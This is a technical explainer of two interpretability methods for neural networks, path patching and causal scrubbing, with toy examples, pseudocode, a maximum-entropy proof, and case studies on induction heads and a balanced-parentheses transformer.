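The combined score is lower than any of the separate scores because each separate test leaves the other two inputs intact. The first combined score is strikingly low for such a well-known explanation of such a small model.

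The key's score had barely improved, which suggested that the induction heads also use earlier tokens. If the text contains "A1 A2 B", a second "A1 A2" is better evidence that B comes next than A2 alone. Allowing the queries and keys to use three recent tokens raised the combined score to 55.2%.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for what was still missing by examining individual tokens where the patched model's loss differed from the original's. One text mentioned the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model predicted "Folk" by induction, so the patched model, which was worse at induction, had a lower loss on "Jazz". But the patched model did worse on the second "Newport" and on other names that had appeared before. The researchers concluded that head 1.5 also performs a cruder heuristic, "parroting", which makes a token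 more likely just because it has already appeared.

Separate results for two kinds of token fit this explanation. The unexplained effect was 24% of the baseline (0.219 against 0.907) on tokens where induction helps, and 54% (0.777 against 1.444) on less common tokens that repeat an earlier one. Adding the paths that head 1.5 would need for parroting brought the combined score to 73.5%.

Some of the rise from 28.2% to 73.5% is expected, because most of the revisions protected more paths and protecting every path gives 100% by definition. Head 1.5's attention patterns also support parroting, since the head attends back to particular names regardless of context. About a quarter of the two heads' effect remained unexplained, even though the model had no MLPs.

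### A number and a hyphen in GPT-2

The second experiment used GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). The prompts were "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100. The models tend to continue with a somewhat larger number, especially a round one. To find which heads use the value of N, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took each head in turn, sent a prompt with a different number along all paths through it, kept everything else clean, and averaged the KL divergence over 100 pairs. They compared the results with those from zero ablation and from adding noise to the input.

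Path patching picked out fewer heads than noise did. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 in GPT-2 small illustrate a possible reason. The figures are the probability that the model continues with a number of any kind:

| Heads changed | Noise | A different number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that these two heads help the model recognise that a number precedes the hyphen. Noise would disrupt that recognition, but replacing N with a different number would not, so path patching leaves these heads out when the question is about N's value. They add that nobody can be certain which method gives the better picture without knowing the true mechanism.

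They then built a hypothesis for GPT-2 small by adding heads in order of their individual effects. With only heads 9.1 and 8.8 treated as important, it explained 72.8%, and with eight of the 144 heads it explained 98.0%. This is far better than the result for induction, but the behaviour is much narrower, covering one sentence in which only the number changes.

### What a high score leaves open

A high score shows that the hypothesis is faithful, but not that it is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that decide an output by majority vote. With five of them, a hypothesis that includes any three has an unexplained effect of zero, even though the other two take part in every vote.

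The score also doesn't depend on what a component computes with the information it receives. The hypothesis that both paths in the toy network matter scores 100% whether B computes 2A + 1 or A², because the tester leaves both paths on the clean input. Similarly, the eight heads in GPT-2 small carry nearly all of the number's influence on the next token, but the test can't show whether some of them favour larger numbers and others favour round ones.

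## Testing what each part computes with causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests what each component computes by also swapping the activations of the important parts, which path patching leaves unchanged. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component only computes whether a number is greater than 3. Replacing its activation for an 8 with its activation for a 5 should then leave the model's performance intact. If performance drops, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. In a single run, causal scrubbing makes every swap that should be harmless under the hypothesis and measures how much performance remains.

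### What a formal hypothesis contains

The tester starts with a dataset and a function, and tries to explain the function's average over that dataset. To explain why a model achieves low loss, for example, the tester can use a dataset of prompts with their correct answers and a function that runs the model and computes the loss. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, point out that induction heads also seem to perform a looser kind of induction, in which seeing A followed by B leads them to make tokens like B more likely after tokens like A. Whether a hypothesis has to account for this depends on which prompts the tester includes.

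The hypothesis itself has three parts:

- **G** is a computational graph that gives the same output as the function on every input.
- **I**, the interpretation, is a second graph, whose nodes are simple features of the input, such as "the first number is greater than 3".
- **c**, the correspondence, pairs each node of I with a node of G.

No two nodes of I can map to the same node of G. Wherever I has an edge, G must have one between the corresponding nodes, so a hypothesis can't include a connection that the network lacks. The input and output of I map to those of G. Any node of G that no node of I maps to is unimportant under the hypothesis.

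The correspondence doesn't specify how a feature appears in an activation. The test uses I only to group inputs, putting two inputs in the same group for a node if the node has the same value on both. Within a group, the matching activations should be interchangeable. Redwood Research acknowledges that this is a weaker claim than "this activation represents this feature". For example, nodes labelled "greater than 3" and "3 or less" sort the inputs into the same two groups, so the test can't distinguish them.

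The interpretation doesn't have to solve the task perfectly. If the features in I give the wrong answer on some inputs, the hypothesis implies that the model gets those inputs wrong too.

### The two permitted swaps

Redwood Research explains the method with a toy network that receives three numbers and predicts a label, true or false. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, and D computes the OR of the two results. The hypothesis also says that the third number and component C do not affect the output.

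The tester can replace an important component's activation with its activation on another input if the two inputs agree on the feature the component is claimed to compute. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so A's activations on them are interchangeable. B's are not, because the second number is greater than 3 only in the first input. D's are interchangeable because the OR is true for both inputs.

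Where something is unimportant under the hypothesis, the tester can use an activation from any input. This applies to everything C sends to D, and to single connections, such as those carrying the second and third numbers to A or the first and third to B.

In the treeified model, both swaps are equivalent to changing some copies of the input. Replacing A's activation is the same as feeding a different input to everything upstream of A.

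### The algorithm

Chan and colleagues treat a hypothesis as a list of forbidden swaps. Any swap that isn't on the list should do no harm, so the algorithm makes as many as it can in every run. It works backwards from the output:

```
scrub(node, x):
    if node is an input: return its value on x
    r = a random input from the dataset
    for each parent p of c(node) in G:
        if p is the partner of some parent q of node in I:
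            x' = a random input that agrees with x on q
            value[p] = scrub(q, x')
        else:
            value[p] = the activation of p on r
    return the output of c(node), computed from value

score = average of scrub(output, x) over random inputs x
```

At each important node, the algorithm picks a new input that matches the current one on the claimed feature, then repeats this at the node's parents, starting from the new input. Each new input only has to match the one from the previous step, so the inputs used near the start of the network can have very little in common with the original input.

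In a later discussion of causal scrubbing, one of its developers concluded that a simpler method would not have been enough. The aim was to score a whole explanation with a single number, and the developer saw no way to do that without applying every intervention at once. This increases the running time, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output.

### One run by hand

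Two invented inputs, (1, 2, 9) and (2, 9, 1), complete a small dataset for the toy network. The label of (1, 2, 9) is false, and the labels of (2, 9, 1), (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are true. Suppose the run begins with (5, 6, 7) and uses its label.

| Component | What its input must satisfy | Inputs that qualify | Input picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | OR is true, as for (5, 6, 7) | (5, 6, 7), (8, 0, 4), (2, 9, 1) | (8, 0, 4) |
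| A | First number above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (5, 6, 7), (8, 0, 4) | (5, 6, 7) |
| B | Second number 3 or less, as in (8, 0, 4) | (8, 0, 4), (1, 2, 9) | (1, 2, 9) |
| C | Nothing | All four | (2, 9, 1) |

The algorithm then replaces the unimportant numbers that A and B receive. A keeps its 5 but takes its other two numbers from a random input, say (1, 2, 9), so it runs on (5, 2, 9). B keeps its 2 and takes the other two from another random input, say (8, 0, 4), so it runs on (8, 2, 4). If the hypothesis is correct, A signals "true" and B signals "false", so D signals "true", which matches the label. B would have signaled "true" on (5, 6, 7), but this difference doesn't matter if D computes an OR.

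Now suppose A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 6. The intact network still gets all four inputs right, because B signals "true" on (5, 6, 7) even though A signals "false". In the scrubbed run, however, A receives a 5, both A and B signal "false", and the network gives the wrong answer. Over many runs, all 16 combinations of an input for A and an input for B are equally likely. The network gets two of them wrong, those where A receives the 5 and B receives the 0 or the 2. The scrubbed network therefore has an error rate of 1/8, compared with 0 for the intact one.

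### Loss recovered

An error rate of 1/8 is hard to interpret without knowing how bad the network could have been. Chan and colleagues put the scrubbed loss on a scale that runs from 0% for a randomised baseline to 100% for the intact model:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{E_{\text{scrubbed}} - E_{\text{randomised}}}{E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{randomised}}} \times 100\%$$

$E_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's average loss, and $E_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its average loss over scrubbed runs. For $E_{\text{randomised}}$, the tester shuffles the correct labels among the model's outputs. The model's guesses and confidence stay the same, but they are no longer related to the inputs.

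In the toy example, the network outputs "true" three times and "false" once. If a tester shuffles the four labels, the single "false" label lands on the "false" output a quarter of the time, and in that case there are no errors. Otherwise, two of the four answers are wrong. The randomised error rate is therefore 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. With the error rate as the loss, the fraction of loss recovered is (1/8 − 3/8) / (0 − 3/8), or 67%.

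The shuffled baseline is worse than a sensible guess. A network that ignored its input and always answered "true" would be wrong only a quarter of the time, which counts as 33% recovered. Chan and colleagues still choose this baseline because they want to explain why the model makes the guesses it makes. Someone with no explanation could only propose that the model's inputs and outputs are unrelated, and shuffling gives exactly the loss that this proposal implies. Chan and colleagues use the percentage to compare hypotheses, and they warn that it means little as a fraction and can be negative or exceed 100%.

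Loss recovered compares two averages, so an improvement on one input can offset damage on another. The average unexplained effect in path patching avoids this by comparing outputs one input pair at a time. Chan and colleagues considered comparing the full distribution of outputs but decided against it because a hypothesis would have to account for noise. Even a network with random constants, which has learned nothing, produces a particular output for every input, and an explanation would have to reproduce it. Matching the full distribution also wouldn't prove the claims about the model's internals.

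### More specific hypotheses face more swaps

A vaguer hypothesis about the same toy network might be only that D's activation depends on whether either number is greater than 3, with no claims about A and B. The tester would then replace D's whole activation with its value from a normal run on the replacement input. This hypothesis scores 100% on the network in which A really checks for numbers above 6, because that network answers correctly for all four inputs. The vague hypothesis is true on this dataset, while the detailed one is false and scores lower because it allows swaps that the vague one doesn't.

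The same reasoning applies to whole algorithms. Quicksort and merge sort both turn a list into a sorted list, so an interpretation with a single node for "the sorted list" fits a model that uses either one. A reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that if the interpretation splits quicksort into several nodes, it should fail the scrubbing test on a model that uses merge sort.

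A tester can also list only the paths that matter, without specifying what feature any component computes. Chan and colleagues did this in one of the induction hypotheses they tested, which treats one connection into the induction heads as unimportant.

Redwood Research recommends starting with very broad claims, which fit the model's behaviour almost automatically, and checking the score as they are made more specific. A drop in the score then points to the added detail that caused it, although a detail can be wrong without lowering the score.

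### Whether unimportant parts share an input

When a hypothesis includes several unimportant activations, there is more than one way to replace them. Suppose node V receives two unimportant activations, from R and S, and node Z receives two more, from X and Y. The tester could take all four replacements from one random input, use one input for each pair, or use four different inputs. Chan and colleagues regard all three as reasonable experiments that test slightly different hypotheses.

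The difference matters when unimportant activations cancel each other, as some paths do in path patching. If S always outputs the negative of R's output, a shared input keeps V's total at 0. With separate inputs, R might output 4 while S outputs −1, giving V a total of 3, which never happens in the intact model. Separate inputs therefore test the stronger claim that the relationship between R and S is also unimportant.

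By default, all the unimportant parents of a node share one random input, and each node gets a separate one, so the pseudocode picks `r` once per node. If every unimportant parent had its own input, the result would depend on how the tester drew the graph. An attention layer would receive one random input if drawn as a single node, but 12 if drawn as 12 heads. Chan and colleagues add that the inputs to the treeified model should keep some of their usual correlations, even though nobody knows exactly which ones matter. Path patching, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define it, goes further and gives every unimportant path in the model the same input.

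A tester who wants a different arrangement can build it into the graphs. Merging X and Y into one node forces them to share an input, while keeping them separate allows different inputs. The tester then gives each of these nodes, merged or separate, a partner in I that has the same value on every input. Because the partner's value never changes, any input can supply the replacement. Every node of G then has a partner, and the hypothesis leaves no choice about how to sample.

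### The maximum-entropy result

Chan and colleagues prove that the algorithm's random choices form a principled test in one precise sense, which involves entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random choice is. A choice among 16 equally likely options has an entropy of 4 bits, and the entropy is lower if some options are more likely than others.

Take a hypothesis in which every node of G has a partner, and treeify both graphs. If the input now appears $n$ times, a scrubbed run feeds in $n$ inputs, $x_1$ to $x_n$. The theorem says that scrubbing draws them from the distribution

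$$\tilde{P} = \arg\max_P H_P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{values entering } u) = P_0(\text{values entering } u)$$

for every node $u$ of the treeified interpretation. Here $H_P$ is the entropy, and $P_0$ describes normal runs, in which all $n$ copies are the same input from the dataset.

Scrubbing preserves the relationships specified in the hypothesis and randomises everything else as far as those relationships allow. In the toy example, the combinations of "true" and "false" that I specifies for A and B occur as often in scrubbed runs as in the dataset. If no input in the dataset had both numbers at 3 or below, the tester would never pair inputs for A and B that made both features false. But A and B receive the same third number in a normal run and usually different ones in a scrubbed run, because that number has no role in the hypothesis.

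The first of the proof's two steps shows that the constraint holds. The algorithm picks a random input, then replaces it with a random member of the same group. It picks each group with probability proportional to the group's size, so the replacement has the same distribution as an input drawn directly from the dataset. The same is true at every stage of the recursion, so each node of I receives its usual distribution of values.

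It remains to show that no other distribution satisfying the constraint is more random. Let $X$ be the values entering some node, $Y$ the node's output, and $Z$ the values on all the other branches. Since $X$ determines $Y$,

$$H(X, Z) = H(X) + H(Y, Z) - H(Y) - \text{MI}(X; Z \mid Y)$$

The constraint fixes $H(X)$ and $H(Y)$. The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much information $X$ and $Z$ share when $Y$ is known and can't be negative. Scrubbing resamples $X$ from the cases that give $Y$, without regard to $Z$, so the term is zero and $H(X, Z)$ is as large as $H(Y, Z)$ allows. Repeating the argument at each node, from the output back to the inputs, gives the theorem.

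The tester can't choose the swaps that favor a hypothesis, because the hypothesis and the dataset together determine how likely each swap is. But the score is an average over these swaps, so a rare swap that does great damage may barely affect it.

### Rewriting the model into an equal form

G can be any graph that gives the same output as the network on every input, so it doesn't have to follow the network's own layout. A tester usually first rewrites the model to suit the hypothesis. If two later components use the same head for different purposes, the tester can copy the head and pair each copy with a different feature. If several heads compute one feature together, the tester can merge them into a single node. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allow the same freedom in path patching, and give an example that splits each layer of a network into two functions that add up to the original layer.

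Splitting a component into a sum is the most useful of these rewrites. For a component $f$ and any function $g$ at all,

$$f(x) = g(x) + \big(f(x) - g(x)\big)$$

To test a claim that doesn't apply to a whole component, the tester makes $g(x)$ one node and the remainder another, and treats the remainder as unimportant.

Causal scrubbing can test whether only one direction of an activation matters. Suppose a head's activation is (3, 4) on the current input, and the hypothesis is that only the first coordinate matters. The tester splits (3, 4) into (3, 0) + (0, 4). If the head's activation on another input is (1, −2), the scrubbed run replaces (0, 4) with (0, −2), and later components receive (3, −2). The same split works for any direction in the residual stream, where $g$ is the part of the activation along that direction.

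**Approximations.** Suppose the hypothesis is that a component outputs the number of open parentheses in a string, and that on four strings with 1, 2, 3 and 4 of them it actually outputs 1.1, 1.9, 3.2 and 3.8. If the approximation $g$ is the true count, the remainders (output minus $g$) are 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2. Scrubbing might give the third string the second string's remainder, which changes its output from 3.2 to 2.9. If a rough count is enough for later components, performance should hardly change. But if $g$ were 2.5 for every string, the remainders would be −1.4, −0.6, 0.7 and 1.3, and the third string's output could fall to 1.1. A poor approximation leaves the real signal in the remainder, so swapping remainders destroys it. Chan and colleagues consider resampling the remainder more informative than setting it to zero.

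**Features that share neurons.** Networks often use one neuron for several unrelated features. Suppose a neuron computes $(u + v)^2$, and the task requires $u^2 + v^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$(u + v)^2 = u^2 + v^2 + 2uv$$

The tester gives $u^2$ and $v^2$ a node each and treats $2uv$ as interference that does nothing useful. With $u = 3$ and $v = 1$, the neuron outputs 16, of which 6 is interference. If the two features rarely occur together, the interference is 0 on most other inputs, so swapping in its value from another input usually gives an output of 10. Occasionally another input receives the 6 instead. The neuron's average error is therefore the same as before, although it falls on different inputs. If some later component had been cancelling the interference, the swap would have disrupted this and raised the loss, showing that the explanation was missing something. The rewrite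 only tests features that the tester has already proposed, so the tester needs another method to find them.

The pieces can combine in ways other than addition. If a layer's output is the product of two functions, a tester can scrub each one separately, though the developers hadn't yet needed to. Redwood Research says that, as far as it knows, the method can represent almost all the hypotheses researchers propose in practice, and this flexibility is a large part of the reason.

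It also has a drawback, which Chan and colleagues call one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems. A table listing the model's output for every possible input is also equal to the model, but nothing in the table corresponds to a head or a layer, so a claim about one of its entries doesn't explain how the network works. Equality of outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that G describes the network's own computation, and a reader can't interpret a score without seeing which rewrite the tester used.

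### Claims that the test can't express

Causal scrubbing lets a tester swap activations between two inputs only if they agree exactly on a feature. If a component tracks the proportion of open parentheses, its activations at 0.500 and 0.501 should be interchangeable, but the method doesn't allow the swap. Redwood Research considers this inconsistent, because the method requires perfect agreement between inputs while researchers accept hypotheses that recover only part of the loss. Splitting off an approximation, as above, avoids some of this problem. The developers also experimented with a generalised version in which a hypothesis assigns a probability to every swap, so that swaps between close values can be more likely than swaps between distant ones. A computer could then search for good hypotheses by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. Some basic questions were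 still open, including how to combine two hypotheses into one.

The dataset must also contain other inputs that match. Redwood Research gives the example of a feature that requires a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 of a text and a particular last name at three other positions. Probably only one text on the web fits. When an input matches only itself, the algorithm replaces the activation with an identical one, so that part of the hypothesis goes untested and the score doesn't drop. In the toy dataset, this would happen if A's claimed feature were the exact value of the first number, because no two inputs have the same first number. Testers avoid this problem if they can generate inputs with the required property instead of searching for them.

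Causal scrubbing can't distinguish features that always occur together in the dataset, because they sort the inputs into the same groups. On the four toy inputs, "the first number is greater than 3" and "the first number is greater than 4" both pick out (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). Adding an input that starts with 4 would separate them. When two features are highly correlated but not identical, confusing them lowers the score little or not at all. Redwood Research describes this as a common way for a hypothesis to be partly correct, and how much it matters depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation that relies on two features coinciding may be good enough to describe behaviour on the dataset, but it can't predict what the model will do on inputs where only one of them is present.

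Finally, scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the claimed features intact. But a hypothesis about computation also predicts how the output should change when a feature changes. For example, if A receives a 1 instead of an 8 while the second number is 0, the toy network should switch from "true" to "false". Testing such predictions requires interchange interventions.

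## Two worked tests: balanced parentheses and induction

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing in two case studies, one on a model that checks whether parentheses are balanced and one on induction heads in a small language model. In both, the researchers started with an explanation they had reached by inspecting the model in other ways, turned it into a formal hypothesis, scored it, and revised it over several rounds.

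### The parenthesis checker

The first model is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A start marker is at position 0, the parentheses begin at position 1, and an end marker follows the last one. Every position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, and the model outputs its classification at position 0.

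The researchers trained the model on 100,000 strings, including some that other models had misclassified, but they tested their explanation only on randomly generated strings, about 26% of which are balanced. The model is almost perfect on these, with a loss of 0.0003 and an accuracy of 99.99%, and it is easier to explain a behaviour that a model actually has.

For the randomised baseline, the researchers shuffled the labels, which raised the loss to 4.30. Accuracy fell only to 61%, because most strings are unbalanced and a shuffled label often matches the model's answer by chance. The loss rose steeply because the model is very confident, so the 39% of answers that were wrong had an average loss of about 11.

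According to the researchers, the model tracks the nesting depth from right to left, so ")" adds one and "(" subtracts one. It then checks that the depth is back at zero at the first parenthesis (the equal-count test) and never falls below zero on the way (the nesting test).

The model seems to track a proportion instead of the depth. Let $p_i$ be the proportion of open parentheses among those from position $i$ to the end of the string. The depth at position $i$ is negative exactly when $p_i$ is above 0.5. For "())(", the proportions from right to left are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The first is above 0.5, so the string fails the nesting test. The last covers the whole string and is exactly 0.5, so the string passes the equal-count test.

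The researchers assigned the steps to parts of the network as follows:

- Head 0.0 computes the proportions. At each position, it spreads its attention roughly evenly over that position and all later ones, and open and closed parentheses push its output in opposite directions.
- The MLPs in the first two layers turn the proportions into a pass or a fail.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the equal-count test from position 1 to position 0.
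- Head 2.1 looks for a failure of the nesting test at any position and writes the result at position 0.

They already had evidence that this explanation wasn't quite right. For each string, they had estimated how far heads 2.0 and 2.1 pushed the model towards "balanced" or "unbalanced". If head 2.0 only compared the counts, it would push towards "balanced" on strings that fail only the nesting test, but it pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of them. Head 2.1 sometimes pushed towards "balanced" on strings that fail both tests. These estimates showed that the explanation was flawed or incomplete, but not how much of the model's performance it missed.

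### Three heads and two tests

Experiment 1a tested the broadest part of the explanation. Under this hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 send the result of the equal-count test to the output, head 2.1 sends the result of the nesting test, and the output's other direct inputs don't matter.

Each scrubbed run starts with a reference string, which supplies only the correct label. The tester then draws four other strings. Two of them, one for head 1.0 and one for head 2.0, must agree with the reference string on the equal-count test. The third, for head 2.1, must agree with it on the nesting test. The fourth can be any string, and it supplies everything else. The model never processes the reference string, so it can get the label right only if the three heads' activations carry the claimed information.

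Over 2,000 such runs, the average loss was 0.52. The loss recovered is therefore

$$\frac{0.52 - 4.30}{0.0003 - 4.30} = \frac{-3.78}{-4.2997} \approx 0.88$$

or 88%. The errors were very uneven. The scrubbed model had an average loss of 0.25 on unbalanced strings but 1.31 on balanced ones, so it was leaning heavily towards "unbalanced". Some of the permitted swaps were evidently bringing signs of imbalance into runs whose label was "balanced".

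The earlier estimates suggested where these signs came from. A string such as ")(()" has two parentheses of each kind, so it passes the equal-count test, but it can't be balanced because it starts with a closing parenthesis. Head 2.0 pushed towards "unbalanced" on strings that start this way. Experiment 1a could still take head 2.0's activation from such strings when the reference string was balanced.

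In experiment 1b, the researchers changed the feature for heads 1.0 and 2.0 to a combined test of whether the counts are equal and the string starts with an open parenthesis. An algorithm wouldn't need this extra check, because a string that starts with ")" always fails one of the original tests. But the claim is about what the heads compute, and the check changes which swaps are permitted.

After the change, strings like ")(()" could no longer stand in for balanced strings, but they could now stand in for strings with unequal counts. The loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65 on balanced strings and from 0.25 to 0.18 on unbalanced ones, bringing the overall loss to 0.30 and the score to 93%. If the heads had given weaker evidence of imbalance on strings like ")(()", the new swaps would have raised the loss on unbalanced strings.

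The researchers note that the first score alone would not have shown the need for this improvement. The equal-count test and the combined test agree on most strings, so confusing them lowers the score only slightly. To find this kind of error, they suggest running two experiments that differ only in whether one component is scrubbed, then looking at which replacement strings hurt performance most.

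### Tracing the equal-count test back to the input

Experiment 1b leaves open how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information. In experiment 2a, the researchers claimed that both heads use only the information at position 1, where the embedding indicates whether the first parenthesis is open and head 0.0's output indicates whether the string passes the combined test.

The tester now draws strings in stages. The first string, for head 1.0, must agree with the reference string on the combined test. The second, which supplies head 0.0's output, must agree with the first on the same test. The third, which supplies the embedding, only has to agree with the first on whether it starts with an open parenthesis, so its counts can be anything. The tester draws a separate set of strings for head 2.0.

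The loss rose from 0.30 to 0.55. The published score is 88%, although a loss of 0.55 gives 87%. One likely reason the score fell is a route that the hypothesis treats as unimportant. The researchers had some initial evidence that head 1.1 recognises certain nesting failures and copies this information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. This route would also explain why head 2.0 reacts to strings that fail only the nesting test.

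They also ran a control in which head 0.0's output on these paths came from a random string. If head 0.0 didn't matter there, the score should have stayed the same, but it fell from 88% to 84%, which the researchers describe as significantly lower. This supports the claim about head 0.0, but only those four points depend on it. Most of the score comes from the rest of the hypothesis, including the whole activation of head 2.1, which experiment 2a leaves as it was in 1b.

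Experiment 2b added a claim about how head 0.0 represents the proportion. In the first layer, the head's values depend almost entirely on whether a token is an open or a closed parenthesis and hardly at all on its position. The vectors for the two kinds point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. If they were exactly $v$ and $-v$, and the head spread its attention evenly over the rest of the string, its output would be

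$$p\,v + (1-p)(-v) = (2p-1)\,v$$

This is zero when the proportion is 0.5, $0.2v$ when it is 0.6 and $-0.2v$ when it is 0.4. The head would therefore represent the proportion as a distance along one direction.

To test this, the researchers used the rewrite that splits a component's output into an approximation and a remainder. They predicted head 0.0's output from the proportion and let the remainder come from any string. The loss was 0.53 and the score was still 88%. Discarding the original remainder did no measurable harm, so the prediction seems to capture what heads 1.0 and 2.0 use. The result doesn't add to the evidence that head 0.0 computes this particular proportion because, as the researchers point out, an error about that would already have lowered the score in 2a.

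### Splitting the nesting test by position

Head 2.1 is harder to explain because it has to combine information from the whole string. Under the hypothesis in experiment 3a, its input at each position indicates whether the nesting test passes there. The tester can therefore draw a separate string for every position, as long as each one gives the same test result at its position as head 2.1's own string.

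The researchers added two restrictions. First, each replacement string had to be long enough to have a parenthesis at the position in question, because they didn't want to make claims about what happens beyond the end of a string. Second, they allowed swaps at the end marker's position only between strings that end in the same parenthesis. They had patched one position at a time, looked at which replacement strings produced a high loss, and found that the end marker's position carries some information about the last parenthesis. This second restriction improved the loss by about two standard errors.

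The score was 77%, with a loss of 0.97 overall and 3.61 on balanced strings. Experiment 3a is an unusually strict test, because head 2.1 responds to a failure at any position. Suppose 5% of the activations that pass the nesting test at their own position still carry some sign of imbalance. If the tester draws 40 of them independently, the chance that none carries such a sign is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. A small error in the claimed feature would then make the scrubbed model classify most balanced strings as unbalanced.

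One source of such signs turned out to be head 0.0. The hypothesis assumes that it attends only to the current position and later ones, but it also gives some attention to earlier positions. If the earlier positions receive a share $b$ of the attention, the head computes something closer to

$$p_{\text{adj}} = b\,p_{\text{before}} + (1-b)\,p_{\text{after}}$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ is the proportion of open parentheses before the position and $p_{\text{after}}$ is the proportion from that position to the end.

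At position 5 of the string "((((()", the last two parentheses are "()", so $p_{\text{after}}$ is 0.5 and the string passes the original nesting test there. The four earlier parentheses are all open, so $p_{\text{before}}$ is 1. If $b$ were 0.2, the adjusted proportion would be 0.6 and the string would fail. Under experiment 3a, the activation at this position could replace one from a balanced string, even though it contains evidence of imbalance.

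A hypothesis with the adjusted proportion still has to classify strings correctly. If a string has equal counts, and a fraction $w$ of it lies before the position, then $w\,p_{\text{before}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{after}} = 0.5$. Subtracting this from the formula above gives

$$p_{\text{adj}} - 0.5 = (w - b)(p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}})$$

The head always gives the earlier positions less than their share of the attention, so $w - b$ is positive. The adjusted proportion is therefore above 0.5 exactly when $p_{\text{after}}$ is above $p_{\text{before}}$. Since the two average out to 0.5, this is equivalent to $p_{\text{after}} > 0.5$. So the original and adjusted tests agree on every string with equal counts, and other strings fail the equal-count test anyway.

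With this change, experiment 3b scored 84% and its loss fell to 0.68. The improvement came from the balanced strings. The same change made no significant difference in experiment 1b, where the loss was 0.33 instead of 0.30. In 1b, one string supplies the whole activation of head 2.1. A string with a failure anywhere already counts as failing, so it doesn't matter which positions contain the evidence. The mistake about head 0.0 only had a significant effect on the loss once the test could mix positions from different strings.

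### The full hypothesis

Experiment 4 combined the details from 2b and 3b in one hypothesis, which recovered 72% of the loss.

| Experiment | What the hypothesis adds | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts; head 2.1 tests the nesting | 0.52 | 88% |
| 1b | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% |
| 2a | 1b, plus where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.55 | 88% |
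| 2b | 2a, plus how head 0.0 represents the proportion | 0.53 | 88% |
| 3a | 1b, plus head 2.1's input at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| 3b | 3a, with head 0.0's attention to earlier positions | 0.68 | 84% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 | 72% |

The losses from 2b and 3b add up to 1.21, almost exactly the loss in experiment 4, so the gaps in the two halves of the explanation apparently raise the loss separately. The resulting classifier has a higher loss than a constant guess.

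As in the toy network, the more specific hypotheses score lower because they permit more swaps. In experiment 1a, the scrubbed model ran on four strings. In experiment 4, it ran on up to 51: four for each of heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 for head 2.1, and one for everything else. The replacements also stack, because an activation computed from swapped inputs becomes the input to another component.

Experiment 1b takes head 2.1's activation from a single string, so everything upstream of the head is consistent, including details the researchers haven't understood. Experiment 3a uses more strings, which breaks that consistency. If the claimed feature only closely approximates what the head uses, each additional string is another chance for the difference to matter.

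The 72% score therefore doesn't undermine the claims that scored 93%. The broad division of labour between the three heads holds up well on these strings, but the account of how the network computes each test is incomplete. However, two other variants of experiment 3a scored higher despite making more specific claims, for reasons that the researchers regard as unjustified.

### Measuring the effect of induction heads

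The second case study uses a two-layer, attention-only language model with the same size and head numbering as the one in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path patching experiments. Here too, attention patterns suggested that heads 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads and that head 0.0 was the one that mostly attends to the previous token.

The researchers wanted to test their hypotheses on text where induction tends to be useful. For each token A, they compared two simple predictors of the next token. One used only how often each token follows A in general, while the other also used what had followed A earlier in the same text. They listed A if the second predictor did better on average by at least a small margin. The dataset consisted of web texts cut off after a listed token.

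The filter depends only on the last token before the prediction, not on whether induction gives the right answer in that particular text, and the researchers always measure the loss on the real next token. A hypothesis therefore has to account for when the heads use induction as well as how. Scores are lower when the researchers include all tokens, so the filter does favour the hypotheses somewhat.

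On this dataset, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text and the rest of the model ran on the real one, the loss was 0.213. The researchers set the first loss as 100% and the second as 0%, so every score is relative to a difference of only 0.053. In the parentheses experiments, 0% was instead the loss with shuffled labels.

Most of the induction hypotheses list only the paths that matter. As in path patching, each text is paired with one unrelated text, which supplies every activation on the unimportant paths. The pairs stay the same in every experiment, which makes the scores easier to compare.

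### The textbook account in parts and as a whole

Redwood Research started from the simple account that the path patching experiments tested, in which the queries and values come directly from token embeddings and the keys come through head 0.0. Under this naive hypothesis, only what head 0.0 takes from the previous token matters for the keys. The head should also attend to that token regardless of the text, so the scrubbed model takes the head's attention weights from the partner text.

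The researchers first tested each claim separately, leaving the other two inputs intact. The claim about values recovered 90% of the loss, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries only 51%. When they scrubbed all three inputs together, the hypothesis recovered 35%. The loss was about 0.194, much closer to the 0.213 of the model with scrubbed induction heads than to the intact model's 0.160.

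Before revealing the result, the researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and asked them to guess the number. Their guesses were roughly right, so they evidently didn't expect the simple account to explain everything these heads do. Path patching also gave a low first score, 28.2%, for the three inputs together, though with a different measure and on unfiltered text.

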